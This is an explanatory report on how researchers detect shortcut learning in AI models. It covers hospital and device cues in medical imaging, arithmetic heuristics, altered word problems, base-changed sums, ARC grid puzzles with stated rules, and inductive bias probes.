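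Researchers can also search a dataset for possible shortcuts before training a model. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) describes G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. In a collection of medical images, the tool identified image height, image width and year of collection as the most likely sources of bias. A doctor looking for shortcuts would probably not have checked image height first. Like a partial-input test, a dataset check shows which shortcuts are available but doesn't show which ones a model will learn.

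### Changing the hospital or the device

Researchers can test a model on data from another source without first identifying the cue it uses. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the scans were positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They then tested it on scans from Indiana. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

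| Test scans | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| The same scans, ranked only by each hospital's pneumonia rate | 0.861 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

A rule based only on where each scan came from would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. The network could have learned such a rule, since a similar network trained to identify the source was correct for more than 99.9% of the scans from the two training sites.

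The combined score of 0.931 was too high because knowing the hospital helped the classifier rank patients across the training sites. That knowledge does not help within a single hospital, and the classifier did no better at either training site alone than it did in Indiana. The fall to 0.815 therefore does not mean that it was worse at reading scans from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise, because only 39 of the 3,807 scans showed pneumonia.

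A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue. Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each training site and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sites, while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both sites had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new scans from those sites and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which made the hospital a better predictor of pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training sites but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

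Using data from only one hospital may not remove the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency scans without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia.

Even two devices of the same model can differ enough to provide a shortcut. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends light pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound. Broken sensors, noise and other quirks left a "fingerprint" in each device's images. After the researchers corrected the visible faults, a network could still tell two devices apart perfectly. It was almost as accurate with 3-by-3-millimetre patches of tissue, as long as it had the images from all wavelengths.

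Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, and controlled how strongly the device was correlated with the disease. At a correlation of 0.5, with equal groups, 75% of one device's patients would be ill and 25% of the other's. Networks trained at this correlation did well when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one, and did worse as it weakened or reversed. Networks trained without any correlation performed about equally well on all the test sets. When device and disease matched perfectly in training, the networks' answers depended entirely on the device.

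Without such a controlled experiment, poor results at a new site are weak evidence of a shortcut. *Learning Lattice Parameters from Powder X-Ray Diffraction Data Using Invariants* (2026) describes networks that infer crystal structure from X-ray patterns. The networks did best on the experimental dataset whose noise the researchers had imitated in training. Noise can make a pattern harder to read without providing a clue to the answer, so a network may do badly with unfamiliar noise even if it never used noise as a cue.

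Testing at a new hospital can also miss shortcuts that work in every hospital, such as recognizing images from the portable scanners used for the sickest patients. As another example, Zech and colleagues note that many X-rays labelled positive for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, show the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. A network that has learned to detect the tube may miss the condition in emergency department patients who have not yet had one inserted.

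## What a transferable procedure is, and how behaviour can reveal one

Tests for particular cues can miss other shortcuts, so it also helps to start from the method we hope the model has learned and work out how that method would behave. A transferable procedure is any way of computing the answer, whether or not people use it, that stays correct across the task's whole domain, including longer inputs, renamed inputs and new combinations of familiar parts.

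### Four ways to add

Multi-digit addition is a convenient example because it has infinitely many problems and nobody disputes the answers. A network could add two-digit numbers with a lookup table, since there are only 8,100 pairs. But that table would have no entry for 145 + 258, and a table for all pairs of 20-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10³⁹ entries.

Column addition is a transferable procedure. Its steps, repeated for each column from right to left, are to add the two digits and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, and carry 1 to the next column if the result is 10 or more. Adding numbers of any length this way requires only 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry.

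A heuristic gives the right answer on only part of the domain. A crude heuristic for addition leaves out all carries. A better one carries 1 whenever the two digits in the column to the right add up to 10 or more, but leaves out any carry into that column when adding them. This rule is right whenever the answer has two digits. In 145 + 258, however, the tens digits add up to 9, and the carry from the ones column makes that 10. The rule leaves out the resulting carry to the hundreds column and gives 303 instead of 403.

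The table shows how often each method would be right on random numbers, if column addition suffers a slip in 1% of columns.

| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | 50 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table for two-digit numbers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignoring carries | 55% | 30% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| One-column rule | 100% | 96% | 68% | 42% | 10% |
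| Column addition with slips | 98% | 97% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

The one-column rule fails whenever digits that add up to 9 stand directly to the left of digits that add up to 10 or more, except when the 9 is in the leftmost column. Two neighbouring columns form this pattern with probability 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. The share of d-digit problems the rule gets right is therefore

S_d = S_(d−1) − 0.045 S_(d−2), with S₁ = S₂ = 1

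On a test of two-digit sums, the one-column rule would score two percentage points higher than column addition. On longer sums, column addition would score higher. But both methods become less accurate as the numbers get longer, so a decline with length doesn't prove that a model is using a heuristic.

### How the errors differ

If a procedure never uses some property of the input, changing only that property cannot change its answers. Changing the names in a word problem should therefore not change the answer of a model that solves it by working out the quantities. Changing the numbers should not affect which operations the model chooses, although it may affect how often the model makes mistakes carrying them out.

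A procedure made of separate steps should also work on new combinations of those steps. If a model can double a number and add two numbers, and it computes each step from that step's own input, it should be able to add two doubled numbers even if it never did so in training.

Longer inputs require more repetitions of the same steps. If each step fails independently with probability p, an answer that takes n steps is right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The values in the last row of the table decline in this way.

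The pattern of errors can separate slips from heuristics when accuracy alone can't. Slips fall in different places on different attempts, while the one-column rule gives 303 for 145 + 258 every time. Suppose we ask for each ten-digit sum five times and take the majority answer. Column addition with slips would improve from 90% to at least 99% if the slips were independent across attempts, but the one-column rule would stay at 68%.

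These predictions can provide stronger evidence against a procedure than for one, because a heuristic that happens to cover all the renamed, recombined and lengthened problems in a test will also pass it.

### A shortcut as a shorter rule

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, define a shortcut by the length of its description. Let 𝒳 be the training inputs, f* the intended rule, and |f| the number of bits needed to describe a rule f. A rule r is a shortcut if

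r(x) = f*(x) for every x in 𝒳, and |r| < |f*|

In one of their examples, the task is to recognise strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training set contains every string of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else makes no training errors, and it may be shorter than a rule that compares the two halves. But it wrongly rejects 000111. Longer training strings would make this shortcut less attractive, because a list of the accepted strings grows from 6 symbols when the maximum length is 4 to 420 when it is 40, while the general rule stays the same length.

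Another example uses networks of points joined by lines. In the positive training cases, two marked points lie at opposite ends of a single ring. In the negative cases, they lie on separate rings. The intended rule requires the points to be on the same ring and exactly half its length apart, but checking whether any path connects them gives the right answer on every training case. That shortcut fails when the points share a ring but are not opposite each other.

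This definition does not depend on which out-of-distribution tests we choose. It also suggests why training might produce the shortcut, since a learner biased towards short descriptions, like the one Marty and colleagues assume, will learn r rather than f*. But it covers fewer cases than the behavioural definition. The shortcut must agree with the intended rule on every training input, which excludes cues with exceptions, such as the hospital in the pneumonia scans. It is also usually impossible to calculate the shortest description of what a large network has learned, and which description is shortest depends on the language used.

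Yang and colleagues use the definition to compare two kinds of language model. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes its intermediate steps into one growing text and reads all of it at every step. A recursive model opens a separate text for each subproblem, solves it there and passes only the answer back. To work out add(square(double(2)), 1), where every result keeps only its last digit, a recursive model can solve double(2) in a separate text and return 4. The text it uses for the rest of the calculation then contains the 4 but not the steps that produced it.

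A chain-of-thought model could learn to ignore the irrelevant steps. Yang and colleagues prove that it can imitate the recursive model with only a constant-factor increase in size, so the usual guarantee for in-distribution accuracy hardly changes. But they also prove that if the model finds a rule shorter than every rule that fits the training data using only the current subproblem, it must get some training subproblem wrong when that subproblem appears alone. Otherwise, the shorter rule would itself fit the training data using only the current subproblem, so it could not be shorter than every rule that does.

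### Longer calculations and planted shortcuts

Both models were six-layer transformers with roughly 11 million parameters, trained on the same expressions. With enough examples, both were almost perfect on new expressions of the same kind. Yang and colleagues then limited the training set to expressions whose full working took at most 595 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. The table shows accuracy on expressions with longer working.

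| Length relative to the training limit | Recursive | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 times (in-distribution) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25–1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2–2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3–5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The chain-of-thought model had enough room to write out the long calculations, so lack of space doesn't explain its collapse. The collapse doesn't show that it had learned a shortcut either, because these transformers learn a separate code for each position in the text, and training on short texts never adjusts the codes for later positions. The recursive model mostly avoided this problem because its separate texts stayed short. Some of its decline came from subproblems that took up more text than any in training. Without those, its accuracy in the last row would have been 85.0%.

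Yang and colleagues built paired training and test sets to find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned. In training, a planted signal S always agreed with the right answer. The test set used the same kind of task but broke that agreement. The signal was visible in the full working but not in the text the recursive model used for its final answer.

For example, one set used expressions of the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a subproblem with the answer z. The researchers chose Y so that the whole expression would also equal z. If z is 7, squaring it twice and keeping the last digit gives 1, and Y is 6, so the answer is 7. A model can calculate this answer or copy the earlier 7. In the test, Y takes another value, such as 2, so the right answer is 3, but copying still gives 7.

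As in the robot experiment with crossed cues, the shortcut rate is the share of test answers that match the shortcut's prediction:

shortcut rate = (1/n) Σ 1{answer(x) = S(x)}

The indicator 1{…} is 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. Yang and colleagues tested 300 expressions for each of six shortcuts.

| Planted shortcut | Chain-of-thought, training distribution | Chain-of-thought, test | Shortcut rate | Recursive, test |
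|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an earlier result | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Copy a number from an intermediate step | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Add the first three intermediate results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Add the last three intermediate results | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Add up the positions of intermediate zeros | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Check whether the answer's position is odd or even | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

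With ten possible digits, a model that guessed at random would match the shortcut's prediction about 10% of the time, so a rate of 92.7% is strong evidence that the model copied the earlier result. In the last row, the task has only two answers and the shortcut always gives the wrong one, so the shortcut rate is 100% minus the accuracy. The evidence there is the model's accuracy of 9.7%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the shortcut was to add the last three intermediate results, about 19% of the answers matched neither the shortcut nor the right answer, so the model must sometimes have done something else.

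The recursive model did well because its designers had already decided what information each step needed. It can still learn a shortcut from that information. Yang and colleagues excluded versions of the copying task in which the recursive model could work out the hidden value from its own text, because it could then learn to copy too.

### Altered word problems

With large language models, researchers seldom know which shortcuts the training data contain, so they alter existing problems and check whether accuracy falls. If it does, the model may have depended on the original wording or numbers. But the new version may also be harder, the question may be ambiguous, or the model may not be allowed to write enough text to work out the answer. Researchers need a separate control to test each of these other explanations.

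In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-Symbolic by taking 100 questions from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 school-level word problems, and making 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the variants than on the originals, which the researchers took as a sign that the models' logical reasoning was limited.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the comparison with 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. A model that finds one variant of a question hard will probably find the other 49 hard too, so the variants aren't independent tests, and the analysis gave each question its own level of difficulty to account for this. There were also only 100 original questions. If a model gets 80% of such questions right, the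 random choice of questions alone gives its score a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A sample this small can hide a real effect as well as suggest a false one, so we can't conclude that the other 12 models were unaffected.

The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

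γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

A question with the numbers 12 and 150 has a γ of about 3.3, while one with 85 and 940 has a γ of about 4.9. Taking γ into account removed the significant difference in half of the remaining cases.

Another control is to have the model write a short computer program, which an interpreter then runs. The model still has to decide what to calculate, but it no longer does the arithmetic itself. Długosz and colleagues did this in two of their alternative prompts. The other two kept ordinary language and changed the wording or layout of the worked examples. For five of the eight affected models, the difference was not significant under any of the four prompts. Since that includes the two prompts without programs, arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, and the original prompt format must have contributed.

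Długosz and colleagues cite a test by Shrestha and colleagues in which larger numbers often led models to set up the solution badly, even when a program did the calculation. This is evidence against the models having a transferable procedure, because the choice between adding and multiplying should not depend on whether a shop sells 20 apples or 20,000.

Researchers can also build the control into the problems. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs problems that suit a calculation trick with control problems that don't, using the same template and number of digits. For example, 98 × 14 can be worked out as (100 − 2) × 14, while its control might be 73 × 14, where no such trick helps. The paper calls these tricks "shortcuts" in the everyday sense of valid time-savers. When prompts encouraged the models to look for easy calculations, accuracy rose by up to 15% on problems that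 suited a trick but fell by up to 12% on the controls. Number length can't explain this difference because it was the same in both sets. By this report's definition, the trick had become a heuristic, because the models applied it where it did not work. The five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, were small or from before 2025, so the results do not describe the best current systems.

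The GSM-Symbolic results also describe older models, since the re-evaluation by Długosz and colleagues used the original open-weight models. It covered only changes of names and numbers, not the 2024 study's versions with extra difficulty or irrelevant clauses.

### The same digits in another base

An experimenter can change a convention instead of the problem. In base 7, for example, the digits run from 0 to 6 and a column carries at seven instead of ten. A model that can apply the general procedure for addition has to change only one number, from ten to seven, while a model that has learned only the decimal version will make mistakes. In 2023, Wu and colleagues found that language models were considerably worse at addition in unfamiliar bases than in base 10.

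*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) uses the prompt from Wu and colleagues and includes two answers to 66 + 50 in base 7. One is 116, which the decimal rule gives. The other is 146, which is correct because the last column adds up to 6 and the next to eleven, or one seven and four. Since the decimal rule gives a particular wrong answer, an experimenter can calculate a shortcut rate here as well.

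Some problems have the same answer under both rules, so they cannot show which rule a model uses. In base 7, 12 + 13 is 25, just as in base 10. This happens whenever no column reaches seven, which is true of about 24% of sums of random two-digit numbers. A model that ignored the base would score about 24%, so experimenters should report accuracy on the remaining problems separately.

Questions about stories can have the same weakness. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested whether models could work out what one character thinks another character believes about an object's colour. A model with 3 billion parameters was right 94% of the time when the story mentioned only one colour, which it could copy. When the story mentioned two, the model was right only 28% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing between them.

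A model can also get answers right by relying on the order of the sentences. On a simpler task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which character had acted last. It was relying on the most recently mentioned colour, which the overall score did not show. The 7-billion-parameter models solved this task in either order.

Ambiguity is a serious concern in changed-base tests, because a model may treat the question's numbers as decimal when they are already in base 7, or may give its answer in base 10. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses prompts that state that the sum is in base 7, which digits are allowed and how carrying works, along with corresponding prompts in base 10. If a model can do the decimal version but still answers 116 despite these instructions, misunderstanding the question is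 a much less likely explanation.

Models had overcome at least some versions of this difficulty by 2024. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four OpenAI models on number puzzles in different bases, and GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every one. This suggests that capable models can now handle a change of base alone. In another of the study's experiments, o1-mini and DeepSeek still had difficulty with unfamiliar symbols.

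### Long sums and room to work

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave models pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the sum. They used 100 problems of each length. Every model that worked without a calculator or program, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

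Most of the errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model added the numbers as if one of them had shifted by one or more places. In a close carry error, it carried 1 from a column that came to 9, or failed to carry from a column that came to 10. Together these explained 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

Close carry errors fitted a model in which each borderline column fails independently with probability p, so a sum with n such columns is right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. We would expect this pattern from slips in column addition. When the digits are random, about one column in five is borderline, so a 50-digit sum has nine or ten. If p were 2%, a model would get a little over 80% of these sums right.

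The one-column rule would also make close carry errors, but only by missing carries. The models sometimes carried from a column that came to 9, which the rule never does, so it can't be the whole explanation. But a model that estimated whether a column would reach 10 could make mistakes in both directions. Bie and colleagues cite research on smaller models that attributes these errors to a failure to anticipate a series of carries. Language models write the leftmost digit first, so unless they do the sum beforehand, they have to write it before working out the carries further right. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model slips while adding columns or combines several estimates, so we need evidence about the calculations inside the network.

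Misalignment may come from the way models split up numbers. GPT-5 splits them into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. It was significantly more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. Column addition works the same way at any length, so this pattern reflects how the network represents its input.

The instruction to write just the answer also limits how much a model can work out before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models with different amounts of reasoning before the answer. The table shows how often the first 15 significant digits were correct.

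| Model | Addition, least reasoning | Addition, most reasoning | Multiplication, least reasoning | Multiplication, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |

GPT-5's multiplication score rose from 14.2% with minimal reasoning to 97.8%, so the low score can't have come from lacking a usable method. The other models improved too but still got many products wrong. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes earlier research in which models had particular trouble with the middle digits of products. We would expect this from a set of heuristics, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers and a rough estimate gives the first digit, but the middle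 digits depend on almost all the digits of both numbers.

A model that can run a program doesn't need to write out long calculations. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it made errors only when it did not use the program or copied the result wrongly. The combined system had a transferable procedure for addition, even though the network itself did not carry it out. That is enough if we want to know what people can rely on the system to do, but not if we want to know what the network has learned.

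Irrelevant text around a sum should not change the answer either. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports, as a single data point, that OpenAI's o3 correctly identified the task as adding 34,825 and 6,071 in a misleading context but answered 9,496 instead of 40,896. Without repeated trials and the same sum in a neutral context, we can't tell whether the misleading context caused the error or the error was random.

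### New proofs and easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives two recent examples of AI results in mathematics. One is a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, written in the proof-checking language Lean. The other is AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A computer checked the proof in both cases. The systems cannot have recalled these results, because nobody had an answer for them to store. The results are also strong evidence that AI systems can combine familiar steps in new ways, as a transferable procedure should allow.

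However, a system needs only one successful attempt to prove a theorem. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time, and the checker would reject the failures. The system could therefore prove remarkable theorems with a method that usually fails.

Kelly and colleagues measured the opposite end of performance with an exam of questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each set of questions started from a prompt that at least one of five recent models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Each set contained four closely related prompts, giving 544 prompts in all. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants changed the wording, objects or layout.

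The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a set, their average fell to 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%. Yet given several chances, each of the five gave at least one right answer in every set. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, these models seem to have the competence for the tasks but sometimes fail in performance.

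Requiring repeated success accounts for most of the fall to 85.8%, so the fall does not by itself show that the models depended on the exact form of a question. As with contrast sets, occasional errors add up. Even if the variants make no difference, a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The error rates are also probably higher than they would be on a random sample of equally easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that a model had already got wrong.

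Comparing repeated tries on the same prompt with single tries on different variants would help separate these causes. If a model always fails one variant and always passes the other three, its method probably does not cover that variant. If its errors move from one variant to another between tries, they look more like slips.

Even a consistent failure may come from perception rather than reasoning. Questions about visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on those questions than on text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs may have missed the steam in the picture but counted correctly from what it saw. Giving it the same scene as a written list would show whether it can count them.

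## Tests of the rule behind a correct answer

If a model miscounts the mugs only because it overlooked the steam, its performance understates its competence. Performance can also overstate competence, as when a model that adds by the one-column rule gets every two-digit sum right.

Researchers have tried to find out which rule produced an answer either by asking the model for its rule or by giving it a few examples of a new task and seeing how it extrapolates.

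### Grid puzzles with a stated rule

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, is a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler collection of the same kind, with 30 tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

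*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models from 2025 on all 480 tasks: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, the digits 0 to 9 stood for colours. The models had to give a rule in words and an output grid. In an earlier study, people had solved the same tasks as pictures and also written down their rules.

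The researchers sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fitted all the demonstrations but used something else, and an incorrect rule did not fit the demonstrations. Four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of them on average.

In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only number if there was just one. The rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test grid. The made-up rows below show where it works and where it fails.

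| Row | Middle colour | Answer by Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 3 5 3 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 2 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 4 7 | 4 | 7 |

The last row is the second row with colour 2 renumbered as 9. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so renumbering a colour should not change which cell is in the middle. So Claude's rule is a shortcut if the task is to find the middle colour in any row.

Beger and colleagues also tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the digits. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1, in the public evaluation puzzles from ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Averaged over two runs, the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on ARC and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the usual digits through training on ARC puzzles. But they call the experiment preliminary, and rows of punctuation may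 also be harder for a language model to read.

### How often the models found the intended rule

On the text tasks, o3 got 77.1% of the output grids right without tools, compared with 73% for people. Gemini scored 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. Claude would have scored 72.5% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format, so formatting errors, rather than poor abstract reasoning, caused part of its shortfall.

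The researchers classified all three models' rules in a condition where the models could also run Python code. The table shows accuracy in that condition and the kinds of rules that accompanied the correct grids.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
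| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. When o3 worked without Python, it scored 77.1% and the share was about 32%. For people, the share was about 7%, or 9% if we leave out the rules that nobody could classify. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the share for people would rise to 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, but the unclassified rules make the size of the gap uncertain.

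Comparing the models by accuracy is also misleading. Claude sometimes stated the intended rule and then produced a wrong grid, which o3 rarely did. Each model found the intended rule on about 57% of the tasks, including those where its grid was wrong, although o3's accuracy was 20 percentage points higher.

When the grids were shown as pictures instead of digits, accuracy without tools fell to 5.6% for o3, 5.2% for Claude and 4.2% for Gemini, but o3 still stated the intended rule on about 30% of the tasks. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, so a low score on pictures is weak evidence that they could not find the rule. With Python, o3 got 29.2% of the grids right and stated the intended rule on 40.0% of the tasks.

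People saw pictures, whereas the models scored highest when given digits. People working from text might also rely on the order of the digits, and Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They respond that others had taken high scores on the text version as a sign of humanlike abstraction, and that the stated rules show why a high score isn't enough to establish it.

### Are the stated rules faithful?

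These results depend on the assumption that a model's stated rule describes how it solved the puzzle. A model could find the answer one way and then write a plausible rule it never used. To check this, the researchers compared each rule with the grid in the same response. When the puzzles were given as text, the rule accurately described the grid in 98.1% of o3's responses, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. The figures for pictures were similar. All these figures exclude responses with missing or malformed grids or unclear rules.

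This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to the answers, but different rules often produce the same grid. On the row 2 4 7, for example, the answer 4 matches both the intended rule and Claude's. A wrong grid is more informative if it contains the mistake that an unusual rule would produce. In a puzzle where the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. A correct grid would fit both rules, but if a model removes the two smallest shapes when they are in the middle of the grid, its error supports the rule it stated.

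A model may also use different rules on different attempts. Beger and colleagues gave 48 of the text tasks to each model three times. Overall accuracy and the share of each kind of rule were stable, but the models stated the same kind of rule all three times on only 54–56% of the tasks. A stated rule is therefore evidence about one response, and the model may not use the same rule next time.

### Using the same rule in several ways

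In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could do more with a rule than produce one grid. For each of the 400 ARC training puzzles, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, invent a new pair, repair a broken pair, and find a possible input for a given output.

The models got 63–89% of the ordinary output grids right but passed all five of the new tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles. On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models passed all five on 1–8%. Some of this drop comes from requiring a pass on all five tests, because occasional errors add up, as they do with contrast sets.

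The researchers tested whether different uses of a rule expose more failures than repetition does, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Giving the model all five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it one kind of test five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Without the test of inventing new pairs, which gave noisy results, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Repetition would therefore probably have exposed most of the failures that the five tests did.

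The programs also allowed a stricter check on stated rules. When a model had written a program that passed the puzzle's examples but gave a wrong answer on another test, that answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. So most of these errors did not come from consistently applying a slightly wrong rule. But any wrong answer contradicts a fully correct program, so we would expect low agreement even if the model only slipped occasionally. The model also took each test in a new conversation, where it could not see its program and had to work out the rule again.

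### Ten test grids for every puzzle

Another way to test a rule is to apply it to more inputs. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (*ConceptARC at Scale*, 2026) built a generator for puzzles based on the same 16 concepts and used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 puzzles with three demonstrations and ten test grids each.

The best open-weight reasoning model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the individual grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%. If each grid had an independent 63.5% chance of success, the model would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain puzzles, some of which it seems to have mastered. In about 70% of the puzzles, it solved some grids but not others, because it made slips or its rule covered only some of the inputs.

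An experiment with VARC, a much smaller network trained from scratch on the demonstrations, suggests that partial rules are at least part of the problem. VARC solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when it had three demonstrations per puzzle, and in 58.3% when it had 24. The extra demonstrations rule out many of the partial rules and shortcuts that fit the first three, although more training data also helps a network in other ways.

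Mondorf and colleagues then looked at how Qwen3.5-27B represented the puzzles internally after reading the demonstrations. For each puzzle, they calculated the probability that its internal representation was closer to that of another puzzle with the same label than to that of a puzzle with a different label, which would be 50% by chance. In the layer with the strongest separation, the probability was 73.4% when puzzles were labelled by operation, such as recolouring or removing objects, and 64.5% when they were labelled by ConceptARC concept. The figure for operations fell only to 71.6% when the researchers compared puzzles that looked alike.

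This suggests that the network has an abstraction that covers many different puzzles, although not mainly the one the benchmark's designers used to group them. Mondorf and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational, so it doesn't show that the network relies on this abstraction when it answers. They propose changing the internal activity to see whether the answers change.

### The inductive bias probe

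We can also look for a model's rule in how it extrapolates, without asking for the rule directly. A few examples never determine a rule completely, so any learner has to favour some ways of extrapolating over others, a preference called its inductive bias. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a network that has learned how a system works should extrapolate in ways that fit that system, even on a new task.

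Their simplest example is an object that moves along a line of five positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports Vafa's comparison of the object to a frog that jumps between lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". The network receives only the calls. Starting from the first pad, "right" and "right, right, left" both put the frog on the second pad, so these two sequences have the same state. We write φ(x) for the state of a sequence x.

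The test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, has five steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next call in many sequences.
2. Randomly assign 0 or 1 to each state, and make a small dataset of 100 sequences labelled in this way.
3. Train a copy of the network further on that dataset, D, and record its predictions m_D(x) for new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different datasets.
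5. Check whether sequences with the same state tend to get the same prediction, and whether sequences with different states tend to get different ones.

The last step uses two scores:

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

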